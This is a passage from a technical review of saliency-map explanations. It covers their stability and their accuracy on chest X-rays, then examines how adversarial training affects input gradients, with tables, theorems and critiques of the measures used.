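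To test repeatability, the researchers trained the same network twice from different random starting points and compared the two maps of each X-ray using SSIM. On pneumothorax, the similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while two networks trained to locate the disease agreed almost perfectly (0.976). On pneumonia, XRAI reached 0.836, slightly higher than the networks trained to locate the disease. Maps that differ after retraining can each be correct, but when a hospital retrains its classifier, the new maps could point doctors to different places even if the diagnoses haven't changed.

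They report that every method failed at least one criterion. That is less serious than it sounds, because one criterion was to match a network trained on marked regions, which an explanation doesn't have to do. A doctor who wants to know where the disease is would still do better with such a network, as they recommend.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared maps with radiologists' markings. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays as the reference, and a separate group outlined them again to show how well experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6 percent lower than the second group's. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the reference outline 29.4 percent less often than the point chosen by a radiologist.

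The averages hide large differences between findings. For lung lesions, which can be small, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2 percent lower than the radiologists', but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1 percent higher. Grad-CAM also did better when the network was more confident, so its maps tend to be least accurate in the uncertain cases where a doctor might want them most. Saporta and colleagues compared only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so their main results don't count the network's detection errors against the maps, but they also can't show what a map looks like when the network is wrong.

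#### Why poor overlap may be the classifier's fault

Doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest to drain the air. A network can learn that a tube means pneumothorax, and much of the tube may lie outside the collapsed area, as Arun and colleagues point out. If the network relies on the tube, a faithful map highlights the tube and scores poorly for overlap. A map that always coloured the usual site of the disease, regardless of what the network used, would score better. But it would hide the network's reliance on the tube, which could cause the network to miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

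We can't tell from a low score alone whether the network or the map is at fault. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their results is an example. The network was excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes and wires. In 96.9 percent of comparisons, it rated a random X-ray with a device as more likely to contain one than a random X-ray without. Yet Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell on the device only 35.7 percent of the time. Grad-CAM's grid may be too coarse to follow a thin wire, or the network may have relied partly on other signs that a patient was seriously ill. To find out, researchers would have to change the X-rays, for example by editing out the device, and see whether the prediction changed.

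Maps on medical images have the same stability problems as maps on ordinary photographs. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested ten methods on three medical datasets with JPEG compression, speckle noise and reduced contrast, all of which occur in practice, and found that the maps were often unstable. Some methods kept the highlighted area in roughly the same place and others kept the pixel scores similar, so the most stable method depended on the measure. These tests only compare the maps from before and after the image was altered, so they can't show whether either map was right.

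### Doctors rating and using the maps

Papers on new medical classifiers often include doctors' ratings of whether the maps look right. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. All 100 X-rays had been classified correctly, so the rating can't show whether maps for wrong diagnoses would have looked less plausible. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist found that only 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. This was one radiologist's judgment, in a paper that uses Grad-CAM as the comparison for its own method, but the contrast with the first result shows how much such ratings depend on the network, the task and the choice of images.

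Researchers have to let doctors read scans with the maps to find out whether they improve diagnoses. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a large benefit. Three radiologists read 912 CT images first without and then with Grad-CAM maps, and their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, or from about 30 errors to about one. They also read about 25 percent faster with the maps. The maps overlapped well with the lesions in this study, so they may have helped the radiologists find small tumours.

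But the radiologists always saw the images first without the map and then with it. A second look could by itself correct some errors and save time, and no group looked twice without a map. A map that points to a tumour also shows what the network detected. The improvement might therefore have been just as large if the radiologists had seen only the network's prediction, or a box around the suspected tumour.

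Comparing doctors who see only the prediction with doctors who also see a map isolates the map's contribution. Arun and colleagues cite such a study by Sayres and colleagues (2019), who used Integrated Gradients to help doctors grade diabetic eye disease. The method's inventors had expected maps to build trust in this same application. The doctors performed no better with the maps than with the prediction alone.

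## Experiments on adversarially trained classifiers

Most remedies so far change the explanation method rather than the classifier. Nielsen and colleagues had higher hopes for changing the classifier, because adversarially trained networks seemed to give cleaner maps. Other researchers have since measured how these maps differ from those of ordinary networks and how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

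### Gradients that resemble the object

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) compared the input gradients of several kinds of network. The gradients of adversarially trained networks seemed slightly easier to interpret than those of ordinary networks, but penalizing the size of the gradient during training had a much larger effect. Ross and Doshi-Velez said they could make no quantitative claims about these differences.

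A year later, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found a much clearer difference on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and processed it only by clipping extreme values and rescaling it for display. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other features that a person would pick out. Such gradients are now called perceptually aligned.

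The loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same function to every logit can't have produced the effect. But Tsipras and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and called these experiments "only exploratory".

They also changed test images step by step in the direction that raised the loss. On the simplified ImageNet, they allowed changes of length 40 in the $\ell_2$ norm, although they had trained the robust network to withstand changes of length 1. With an ordinary network, the image became a noisy version of itself, but with a robust network it took on features of another class and often looked like a member of that class. This is better evidence than the maps, because the recognisable features changed the network's output. It still doesn't show which features of the original photograph led to the original prediction.

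According to the survey *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhang and Zhu (2019) found that robust networks rely less on texture and more on shape than ordinary networks do. If so, a map that traces a gazelle's outline may be faithful to a robust network, while a faithful map of an ordinary network might spread over the coat. The outline alone doesn't prove that the map is faithful, since Adebayo and colleagues showed that edges can appear in the gradient of a network that has learned nothing.

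More robustness doesn't always make the gradients look better. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) used LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look to people, to compare input gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, with three ways of making networks robust, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. On small ImageNet images, excessively robust networks scored lower on both similarity and accuracy. Anyone who trains a network for its gradient maps therefore has to choose the perturbation budget carefully. The comparison measures resemblance to the data, so a network could score well without its map showing what the network used to classify the image.

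### Maps of noisy images

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the cleaner gradients are also more stable. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each ImageNet photograph and compared the gradient maps before and after. The average rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for robust networks as for ordinary ones.

The ratio is so large because the ordinary networks' correlations were so low. A correlation can't exceed 1, so theirs can't have averaged more than about 0.03. Their pixel rankings after the noise was added were almost unrelated to the rankings before. The robust networks also did better on the other two similarity measures.

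Robust training may protect gradient maps less well from attackers than from random noise. When Levine and colleagues ran a strong attack on MNIST gradient maps, the adversarially trained network did hardly better than the ordinary one.

### Which explanation methods benefit

Most early comparisons used only the plain gradient or SmoothGrad. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues applied nine explanation methods to 12 ImageNet networks. Ten of these were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five designs: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. For each design, they used 2,000 photographs that both versions classified correctly.

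Two of their measures test whether a map locates the object. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The stricter measure uses a second box, drawn around the map's high scores, and the map succeeds if the boxes' overlap is more than half of the total area they cover. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the five designs.

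| Method | Pointing game: ordinary | Pointing game: robust | Box overlap: ordinary | Box overlap: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 72.5 | 84.2 | 42.2 | 51.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 79.2 | 85.3 | 44.1 | 45.8 |
| SHAP (gradient version) | 78.6 | 85.2 | 39.3 | 45.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 85.2 | 85.5 | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| RISE | 91.8 | 91.1 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
| LIME | 79.5 | 76.5 | 45.9 | 45.1 |
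| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.8 | 67.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 90.8 | 88.6 | 60.6 | 57.5 |

Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that robust training improves gradient-based maps but not the others, and their results mostly support this. The plain gradient improved for all five designs, while Grad-CAM hardly changed and three of the four methods that alter the image did slightly worse. On AlexNet, however, the box overlap of Integrated Gradients and SHAP fell.

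RISE is an exception in the other direction, because its box overlap rose for every network design, by 11.7 points on average, more than the plain gradient gained. This gain does not show in the averages for whole groups of methods. It may come from the coarseness of the masks, because Nourelahi and colleagues tuned RISE separately for each network. The best masks had six or seven cells per side for ordinary networks but only three or four for robust ones, and coarser masks give broader maps. On a second set of photographs, which included misclassified ones, RISE did no better on robust networks than on ordinary ones.

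Robust training also improves the plain gradient only to a level that other methods reach without it. The plain gradient's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 86.2 percent of photographs on the robust ResNet-50, compared with 64.5 percent on the ordinary one. For Grad-CAM, the figure was 92.0 percent on both networks. A user who only wants to know where the object is can therefore keep the ordinary network and use Grad-CAM.

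Both measures assume that the network used the object and not its surroundings. If robust networks rely more on the object, their gradient maps should fall on it more often, and the higher success rates would reflect a change in the network as well as in the quality of the maps. The robust GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 also have exactly the same accuracies as those of Bansal and colleagues, so both studies probably tested the same two networks and provide overlapping evidence.

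#### Why the removal tests disagree

Nourelahi and colleagues also used two tests, Deletion and Insertion, which measure the average class probability as pixels are removed or added. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so a lower average is better. Insertion starts with a blank image and adds those pixels first, so a higher average is better. For all three kinds of explanation method, robust networks did better on Deletion and ordinary networks on Insertion.

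The Deletion and Insertion results can't both reflect the quality of the maps. Robust networks are less confident. The robust ResNet-50 gives the correct class an average probability of 0.56, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary version. A lower starting probability lowers the average in both tests, which makes the maps look better in Deletion and worse in Insertion. Across images and networks, the rank correlation between confidence and the Deletion value was 0.78.

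Dividing a network's average Insertion value by its average confidence gives a rough correction. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient's Insertion value was 0.585 for the ordinary network and 0.500 for the robust one. Division raises these to 0.66 and 0.89, which puts the robust network ahead. For Grad-CAM, 0.800 and 0.466 become 0.90 and 0.83, so most of the gap disappears but the robust network stays slightly behind. The corrected figures agree with the pointing game, where robust training helped the plain gradient but not Grad-CAM. Even so, Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks whose confidence differs.

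### The cost in accuracy

In the study by Nourelahi and colleagues, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.2 to 56.3 percent. Across the models tested, the drop ranged from 11.0 points for DenseNet-161 to 21.5 points for MobileNet-v2. The training raised accuracy under attack from below 1 percent to between 22 and 42 percent.

Tsipras and colleagues show with a simple example that the loss of accuracy from robust training can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One feature, $x_1$, equals the label 95 percent of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also $d$ independent weak features, each with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its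 sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 moves that average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ withstands this attack, because 0.06 can't change the sign of 1 or −1, but it is right only 95 percent of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier escapes the choice. If $x_1$ is right with probability $p$, then

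$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99 percent accuracy can keep at most 19 percent under attack.

The two classifiers in the example also have very different gradients. The accurate classifier's gradient is spread evenly over 10,000 weak features, while the robust classifier's gradient is entirely on $x_1$. Both gradients describe their models exactly, because each model is linear before the final step that takes the sign. If ordinary image classifiers also combine many weak cues, their speckled maps may be correct, and robust training would give a cleaner map by producing a classifier that works differently. The cleaner map would not explain the user's original classifier.

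Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training lowered accuracy.

It may also be possible to get somewhat cleaner gradients without losing accuracy. Nourelahi and colleagues included two ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained with AdvProp, a method that uses both ordinary and adversarial images. The better of these had an accuracy of 77.3 percent, slightly above the ordinary network. Its plain gradient pointed to the object in 75.6 percent of photographs, about halfway between the ordinary and the robust network. Its reported accuracy under attack was 69.0 percent, nearly twice that of the robust network, which would mean that the network that best withstands attacks doesn't have the cleanest gradients. But that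 figure is surprisingly high and comes from an attack of only seven steps, so it needs checking with a stronger attack.

### Sparsity and stability

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra smoothing step inside the network. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion MNIST, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on Imagenette, and made saliency maps with the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The scores are averages over 1,000 test images that all three versions of the network classified correctly.

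They started from the one-neuron model $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, in which the gradient can change quickly only if the second derivative $H''$ is large. For Integrated Gradients with baseline $u$, they derive

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x')-\mathrm{IG}(x)\| \le \Big(\sup|H'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac12\sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-u\|\Big)\|x'-x\|$$

The first term comes from multiplying by the input. It remains even in a linear model, where $H''$ is zero and the plain gradient never changes. Both bounds suggest that training should make the network's response smoother, but adversarial training only requires the prediction to stay the same when the input is perturbed. Experiments are needed to show whether it also makes the gradient steadier.

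#### The four measures

The Gini index measures sparsity, meaning how far a map concentrates its scores on few pixels. Bhusal and colleagues sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest and compute

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|\phi|_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels and $|\phi|_{(k)}$ the $k$-th smallest absolute score. If all scores are equal, $G$ is 0. If a share $p$ of the pixels have equal scores and the rest have none, $G$ is $1-p$. Pure Gaussian noise already reaches about 0.41.

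Input-side stability is the SSIM between the map of an image and the map of a noisy copy with the same prediction. Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the logits $z$. Bhusal and colleagues call this measure relative output stability (ROS), and lower values are better:

$$\mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

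The maximum is taken over nearby images $x'$ with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, the pixel-removal test by Rong and colleagues.

#### The results

The table shows the results for the plain gradient.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini (higher is sparser) | ROS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
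| Fashion MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion MNIST, adversarial and smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial and smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
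| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| Imagenette, adversarial and smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the first two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index rose from 0.49 to 0.68. If every pixel were either fully highlighted or not highlighted at all, this would be a drop from 51 to 32 percent of pixels highlighted. Chalasani and colleagues (2020) had already measured such an increase, as Bhusal and colleagues note. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in networks with one hidden layer, the increase arises because adversarial training favors gradients with a small sum of absolute values.

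A sparse map is easier to read but not necessarily accurate, since a map that marked one random pixel would have an almost perfect Gini index. On Imagenette the index hardly changed, but the adversarially trained network withstood the attack on only 12.2 percent of the images, so this result is weak evidence about how robustness affects maps.

SSIM between the maps of clean and noisy images improved on all three datasets, while ROS, the other measure of stability, got worse. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which robust networks give sparser maps that can change noticeably even when the logits barely change.

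#### Whether the stability scores can be compared

The robust networks' worse ROS may come partly from its denominator, the change in the logits. Adversarial training is meant to keep the outputs from moving, so smaller changes in the logits are expected. Suppose the same change in the image changes an ordinary network's map by 30 percent and its logits by 0.10, which gives a ROS of 3. If it changes a robust network's map by 20 percent and its logits by 0.05, the ROS is 4, which is worse even though the map changed less.

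ROS also depends on the scale of the logits. Halving every logit halves the gradient, so the relative change in the map stays the same. But it also halves the denominator, so ROS doubles, even though the predicted class and the displayed map do not change. The robust networks in the study by Nourelahi and colleagues had low confidence, which suggests that their logits are closer together.

The numerator is also a problem because it divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original score. A rise from 1 to 1.1 is a relative change of 0.1, but a rise from 0.01 to 0.11 is a relative change of 10. A sparser map has more scores near zero, so the same absolute change can give it a far worse ROS. The reported trade-off between sparsity and ROS could therefore result from how ROS is calculated.

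Sparse maps can also inflate a network's SSIM score. Where two maps are both nearly blank, their variances and covariance are close to zero, so the constants in the formula push the index towards 1. The claim that robust training makes maps more stable under noise is better supported because Bansal and colleagues found the same effect using rank correlations.

To distinguish these effects, one would need separate figures for the change in the map and the change in the logits, ideally with the maps rescaled to the same total. Bhusal and colleagues report only the ratio of the two, so their data don't establish that robust networks' maps change more than those of ordinary networks.

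#### The smoothing remedy

Bhusal and colleagues suspected that rapid variations in the early layers make the gradient unsteady. They inserted a block after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each channel $A$ of that layer's output with a small Gaussian filter $\mathcal G$, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G(A)\big)$$

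The block adds the original back, so fine detail can still pass through. The blurred copy gives smooth patterns more weight if they help during training.

On Fashion MNIST, the block undid about two thirds of the rise in ROS. On CIFAR-10, it lowered ROS only from 2.55 to 2.54, still well above the ordinary network's 2.33. On Imagenette, it undid most of a small rise but lowered accuracy by another 4.2 points.

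A comparison of filters shows how uncertain these small differences are. The alternatives to the Gaussian filter were a median filter and a mean filter, which weights all nine cells of a 3 by 3 window equally. The Gaussian filter used a window of the same size, but the paper's formula gives it a standard deviation of about 5 cells for a CIFAR-10 image. Its weights are therefore nearly equal, between 0.110 and 0.114, compared with 0.111 for the mean filter. On Imagenette the two filters are even closer.

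The Gaussian and mean filters should therefore give nearly the same results, but on Imagenette the plain gradient's ROS was 2.77 with one and 2.52 with the other. This gap is most likely due to chance variation between training runs, but Bhusal and colleagues don't report the range of that variation. The gap of 0.25 is larger than the 0.14 rise they attribute to adversarial training on this dataset. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 0.05, five times the improvement from smoothing. Only the larger effects, such as the rise from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion MNIST, clearly exceed this variation.

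The experiments also lack two useful comparisons. A block with the learned weights but no blur would show whether the blur matters, and an ordinary network with the block would show whether the block needs adversarial training.

#### Faithfulness

The ROAD results are mixed. A higher value means a larger drop when the highlighted pixels are replaced. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the value from 0.20 to 0.23 for the plain gradient and from 0.42 to 0.49 for Integrated Gradients. On Fashion MNIST, both values fell by 0.01. These results compare different networks, and a less confident network may start misclassifying images sooner whichever pixels are replaced. Replacing random pixels in the images given to each network would show how much of the drop is due to the map. The BlockMNIST and DiffROAR experiments by Shah and colleagues are better evidence. In those experiments, the gradients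 of robust networks highlighted more useful pixels.

### Trust ratings

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students saw maps from all three networks for 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network had produced each map. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

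| Training | Sufficient information | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial and smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training raised trust by about one point on a five-point scale. Smoothing added only 0.06, which is negligible, although Bhusal and colleagues report it as statistically significant. Smoothing had a larger effect on how informative the maps seemed. When students saw the three maps side by side, 58 percent found the smoothed version easiest to understand, 27 percent chose the one from adversarial training alone, and 15 percent chose the ordinary one.

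The trust ratings were nearly in reverse order of accuracy. On both datasets, the ordinary network made about half as many mistakes as the other two, yet its maps inspired the least trust. The students didn't know the accuracies, so their ratings were a reasonable reaction to what they saw. But someone who used these ratings to choose among the three networks would pick one that is wrong about twice as often as the ordinary network.

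The students' comments suggest that plausibility was the reason. They described the ordinary maps as "too noisy" and praised a smoothed one because it "better matches the object". Nobody had to predict what a network would do or judge whether a particular answer was wrong, so the ratings can't show whether cleaner maps would help people accept correct predictions and reject mistaken ones.

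## Why adversarial training changes gradients

Adversarial training limits how much a classifier's output may change when the pixels change slightly. The input gradient measures that change, so the training is bound to affect it. It is less obvious why the gradient becomes sparser and starts to resemble the object in the photograph. Researchers have proposed separate explanations for these two effects.

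### Sparse weights in a linear model

In a linear model, an attacker who can change each input value by at most $\epsilon$ can lower the score by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$, the $\ell_1$ norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. The weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a Euclidean length of 5, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 7 and 5. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the attacker can lower the first model's score by 0.7 and the second's by 0.5. If both models fit the data equally well, adversarial training favours (5, 0), which does not use the second input.

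This preference depends on how the budget limits the attacker. If it caps the Euclidean length of the change, the attacker does best by moving the input opposite to $w$, which lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, or 0.5 for both models. In general, the attacker can lower the score by at most $\epsilon$ times the *dual norm* of the weights, which is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual.

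Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1, one input equals $y$, and a weaker input equals $y/2$. Both sets of weights in the table give each image a score of $y$.

| Weights | Damage from $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Damage from $\ell_2$ attack, $\epsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.120 | 0.089 |

Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks drops the weaker input, and training against $\ell_2$ attacks keeps it. The $\ell_\infty$-trained classifier has a sparser gradient map only because it uses fewer inputs, and the map is no more faithful than the other. If the second input were an exact copy of the first, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) would give the same output and have the same $\ell_1$ norm, so $\ell_\infty$ training would not favour either. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, so it may only weakly favour sparse weights among them.

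### From linear models to two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues extend the argument to networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs and two classes, labelled 0 and 1:

$$f(x)=b_0+\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

For an image with label 0 the attacker wants to raise $f$, and for an image with label 1 to lower it. The average damage over $n$ images, divided by the budget, is a quantity they call the total variation:

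$$\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n\epsilon}\Big[\sum_{y_i=0}\big(\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\big)+\sum_{y_i=1}\big(f(x_i)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} f(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus this damage plus weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\epsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\epsilon(f)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac12\sum_i\big(a_i^2+\|w_i\|_2^2\big)$$

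If the loss is $|f-y|$ and the outputs stay between 0 and 1, the first two terms are exactly the adversarial training objective. For label 0, for example, the loss is $f(x)$, and the worst-case loss is $f(x)$ plus the damage. With cross-entropy, which most image classifiers use, the two objectives differ, but they gave similar results in the experiments.

As the budget shrinks, the damage per unit of budget approaches the dual norm of the gradient, which is $\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The theorem describes what happens when the numbers of images and neurons grow while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink at matching rates:

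$$\frac{\log^{3/2} n}{\epsilon\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\epsilon\sqrt m}\to 0,\qquad \frac{\lambda}{\epsilon}\to\alpha,\quad 0<\alpha<\infty$$

Some subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a function with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all functions with that loss, it has the smallest value of

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the images, and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network can represent $f$. Among equally accurate classifiers, training picks one with small gradients and low complexity. For a linear model, the expression becomes $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$.

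The theorem's conditions are far from those of ordinary training. Lunk and colleagues give $m=n$ and $\lambda=\epsilon=n^{-1/3}$ as rates that satisfy them, but at these rates the sum that must tend to zero is still about 5 with a million images. They also assume that the data have positive density throughout the region considered, whereas photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of pixel arrays.

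The theorem allows cross-entropy, but with this loss the preference for small gradients has no effect in the limit. The expected loss is strictly convex in the classifier's output, so under these assumptions at most one function can reach the minimum. The preference can still matter at the fixed budgets people use in practice, but the theorem doesn't describe those. With the loss $|f-y|$, more than one function can reach the minimum if the two labels are equally likely in some region. Lunk and colleagues built a two-dimensional dataset with such a region. Ordinary training produced a very irregular class boundary through it, while adversarial training produced a short one with stretches parallel to the axes, where only one input matters.

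#### Checks on real images

They also measured gradients on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and on ImageNet with ResNet-50, for several $\ell_\infty$ budgets. With larger budgets, the gradient's average $\ell_1$ norm fell and more of its entries lay below a fixed threshold. Even a small budget that hardly affected accuracy had a clear effect. But halving every entry of a gradient would do both of these things without changing the displayed map. Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on scale:

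$$H(g)=\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. It is 0.03 for (3, 4) and 1 for (5, 0). Hoyer sparsity also rose with the budget on both datasets.

For two-layer networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships, the gradient's Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation objective. Gaussian noise with as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image scores about 0.21, so the robust networks' gradients were about as concentrated as noise. On ImageNet, very few entries of the robust gradient were exactly zero, though most were close to it.

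The best support for the dual-norm explanation comes from a control experiment. When Lunk and colleagues trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, Hoyer sparsity fell slightly as the budget grew. Weight decay alone hardly affected it. Yet networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks also develop recognisable gradients, so sparsity can't be the whole reason robust networks' maps look better.

### Distance to the boundary and resemblance to the image

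A different account starts from the distance between an image and the nearest image that the classifier puts in another class. In a linear two-class model without a constant term, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, write this distance as

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the weights. The more the weights resemble the image, the further the image is from the boundary. For the image (3, 4), the weights (3, 4) give a distance of 5 and the weights (5, 0) a distance of 3. The sparse weights do worse here because they give this image a score of only 15 instead of 25, while the $\ell_1$ argument compared models with equal scores.

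For a network, Etmann and colleagues replace $w$ with the gradient and call the result *alignment*:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla S_c(x)|}{\|\nabla S_c(x)\|}$$

The numerator is the size of the sum of all the scores in a gradient-times-input map. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the image doubles every logit, and each logit equals $x\cdot\nabla S_c(x)$. With biases there is a remainder. Let $g$ be the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's logit and its closest competitor's, and let $\beta$ be the part of that difference that comes from the biases. The estimated distance to the boundary, computed as if the network were linear around the image, then satisfies

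$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\frac{|x\cdot g|}{\|g\|}+\frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

If the bias part is small and the distance is large, $g$ must be aligned with the image. But most maps show the gradient of a single logit, which need not point the same way as $g$, because adding the same function to every logit changes that gradient without changing $g$.

Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness on MNIST and ImageNet by penalising the size of the loss gradient. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the decision boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. Across individual images, alignment and distance were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. A user therefore can't infer from a well-aligned map that a particular photograph is far from the boundary.

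On ImageNet, the product $x\cdot\nabla S_c(x)$ had a median of about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. Alignment uses the absolute value of this product, so it counts both cases as resemblance.

Alignment is also a poor measure of faithfulness. If we replace the gradient in the formula with a copy of the image, alignment reaches its highest possible value, whichever classifier the copy is supposed to explain. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, partly because black pixels add nothing to the product even when the absence of a stroke there matters. Storing the same pixels in a different number range also changes alignment.

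### Gradients and the data manifold

The data manifold is the thin subset of all possible pixel arrays that are natural images. Its *tangent space* at any photograph is the set of directions in which a small change, such as a slight turn of the gazelle's head, still gives a natural image. Changes in most other directions look like noise added to the photograph.

A classifier can depend heavily on directions in which real images don't vary and still classify every real image correctly. Suppose every real image has $x_2=0$ and belongs to the first class if $x_1>0$. The classifiers $x_1$ and $x_1+10x_2$ then agree on every real image. But at the image (1, 0), their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 10), and the distances to their decision boundaries are 1 and about 0.1. Adversarial training would remove the weight on $x_2$, because it makes the classifier easy to attack and doesn't affect its output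 on real images.

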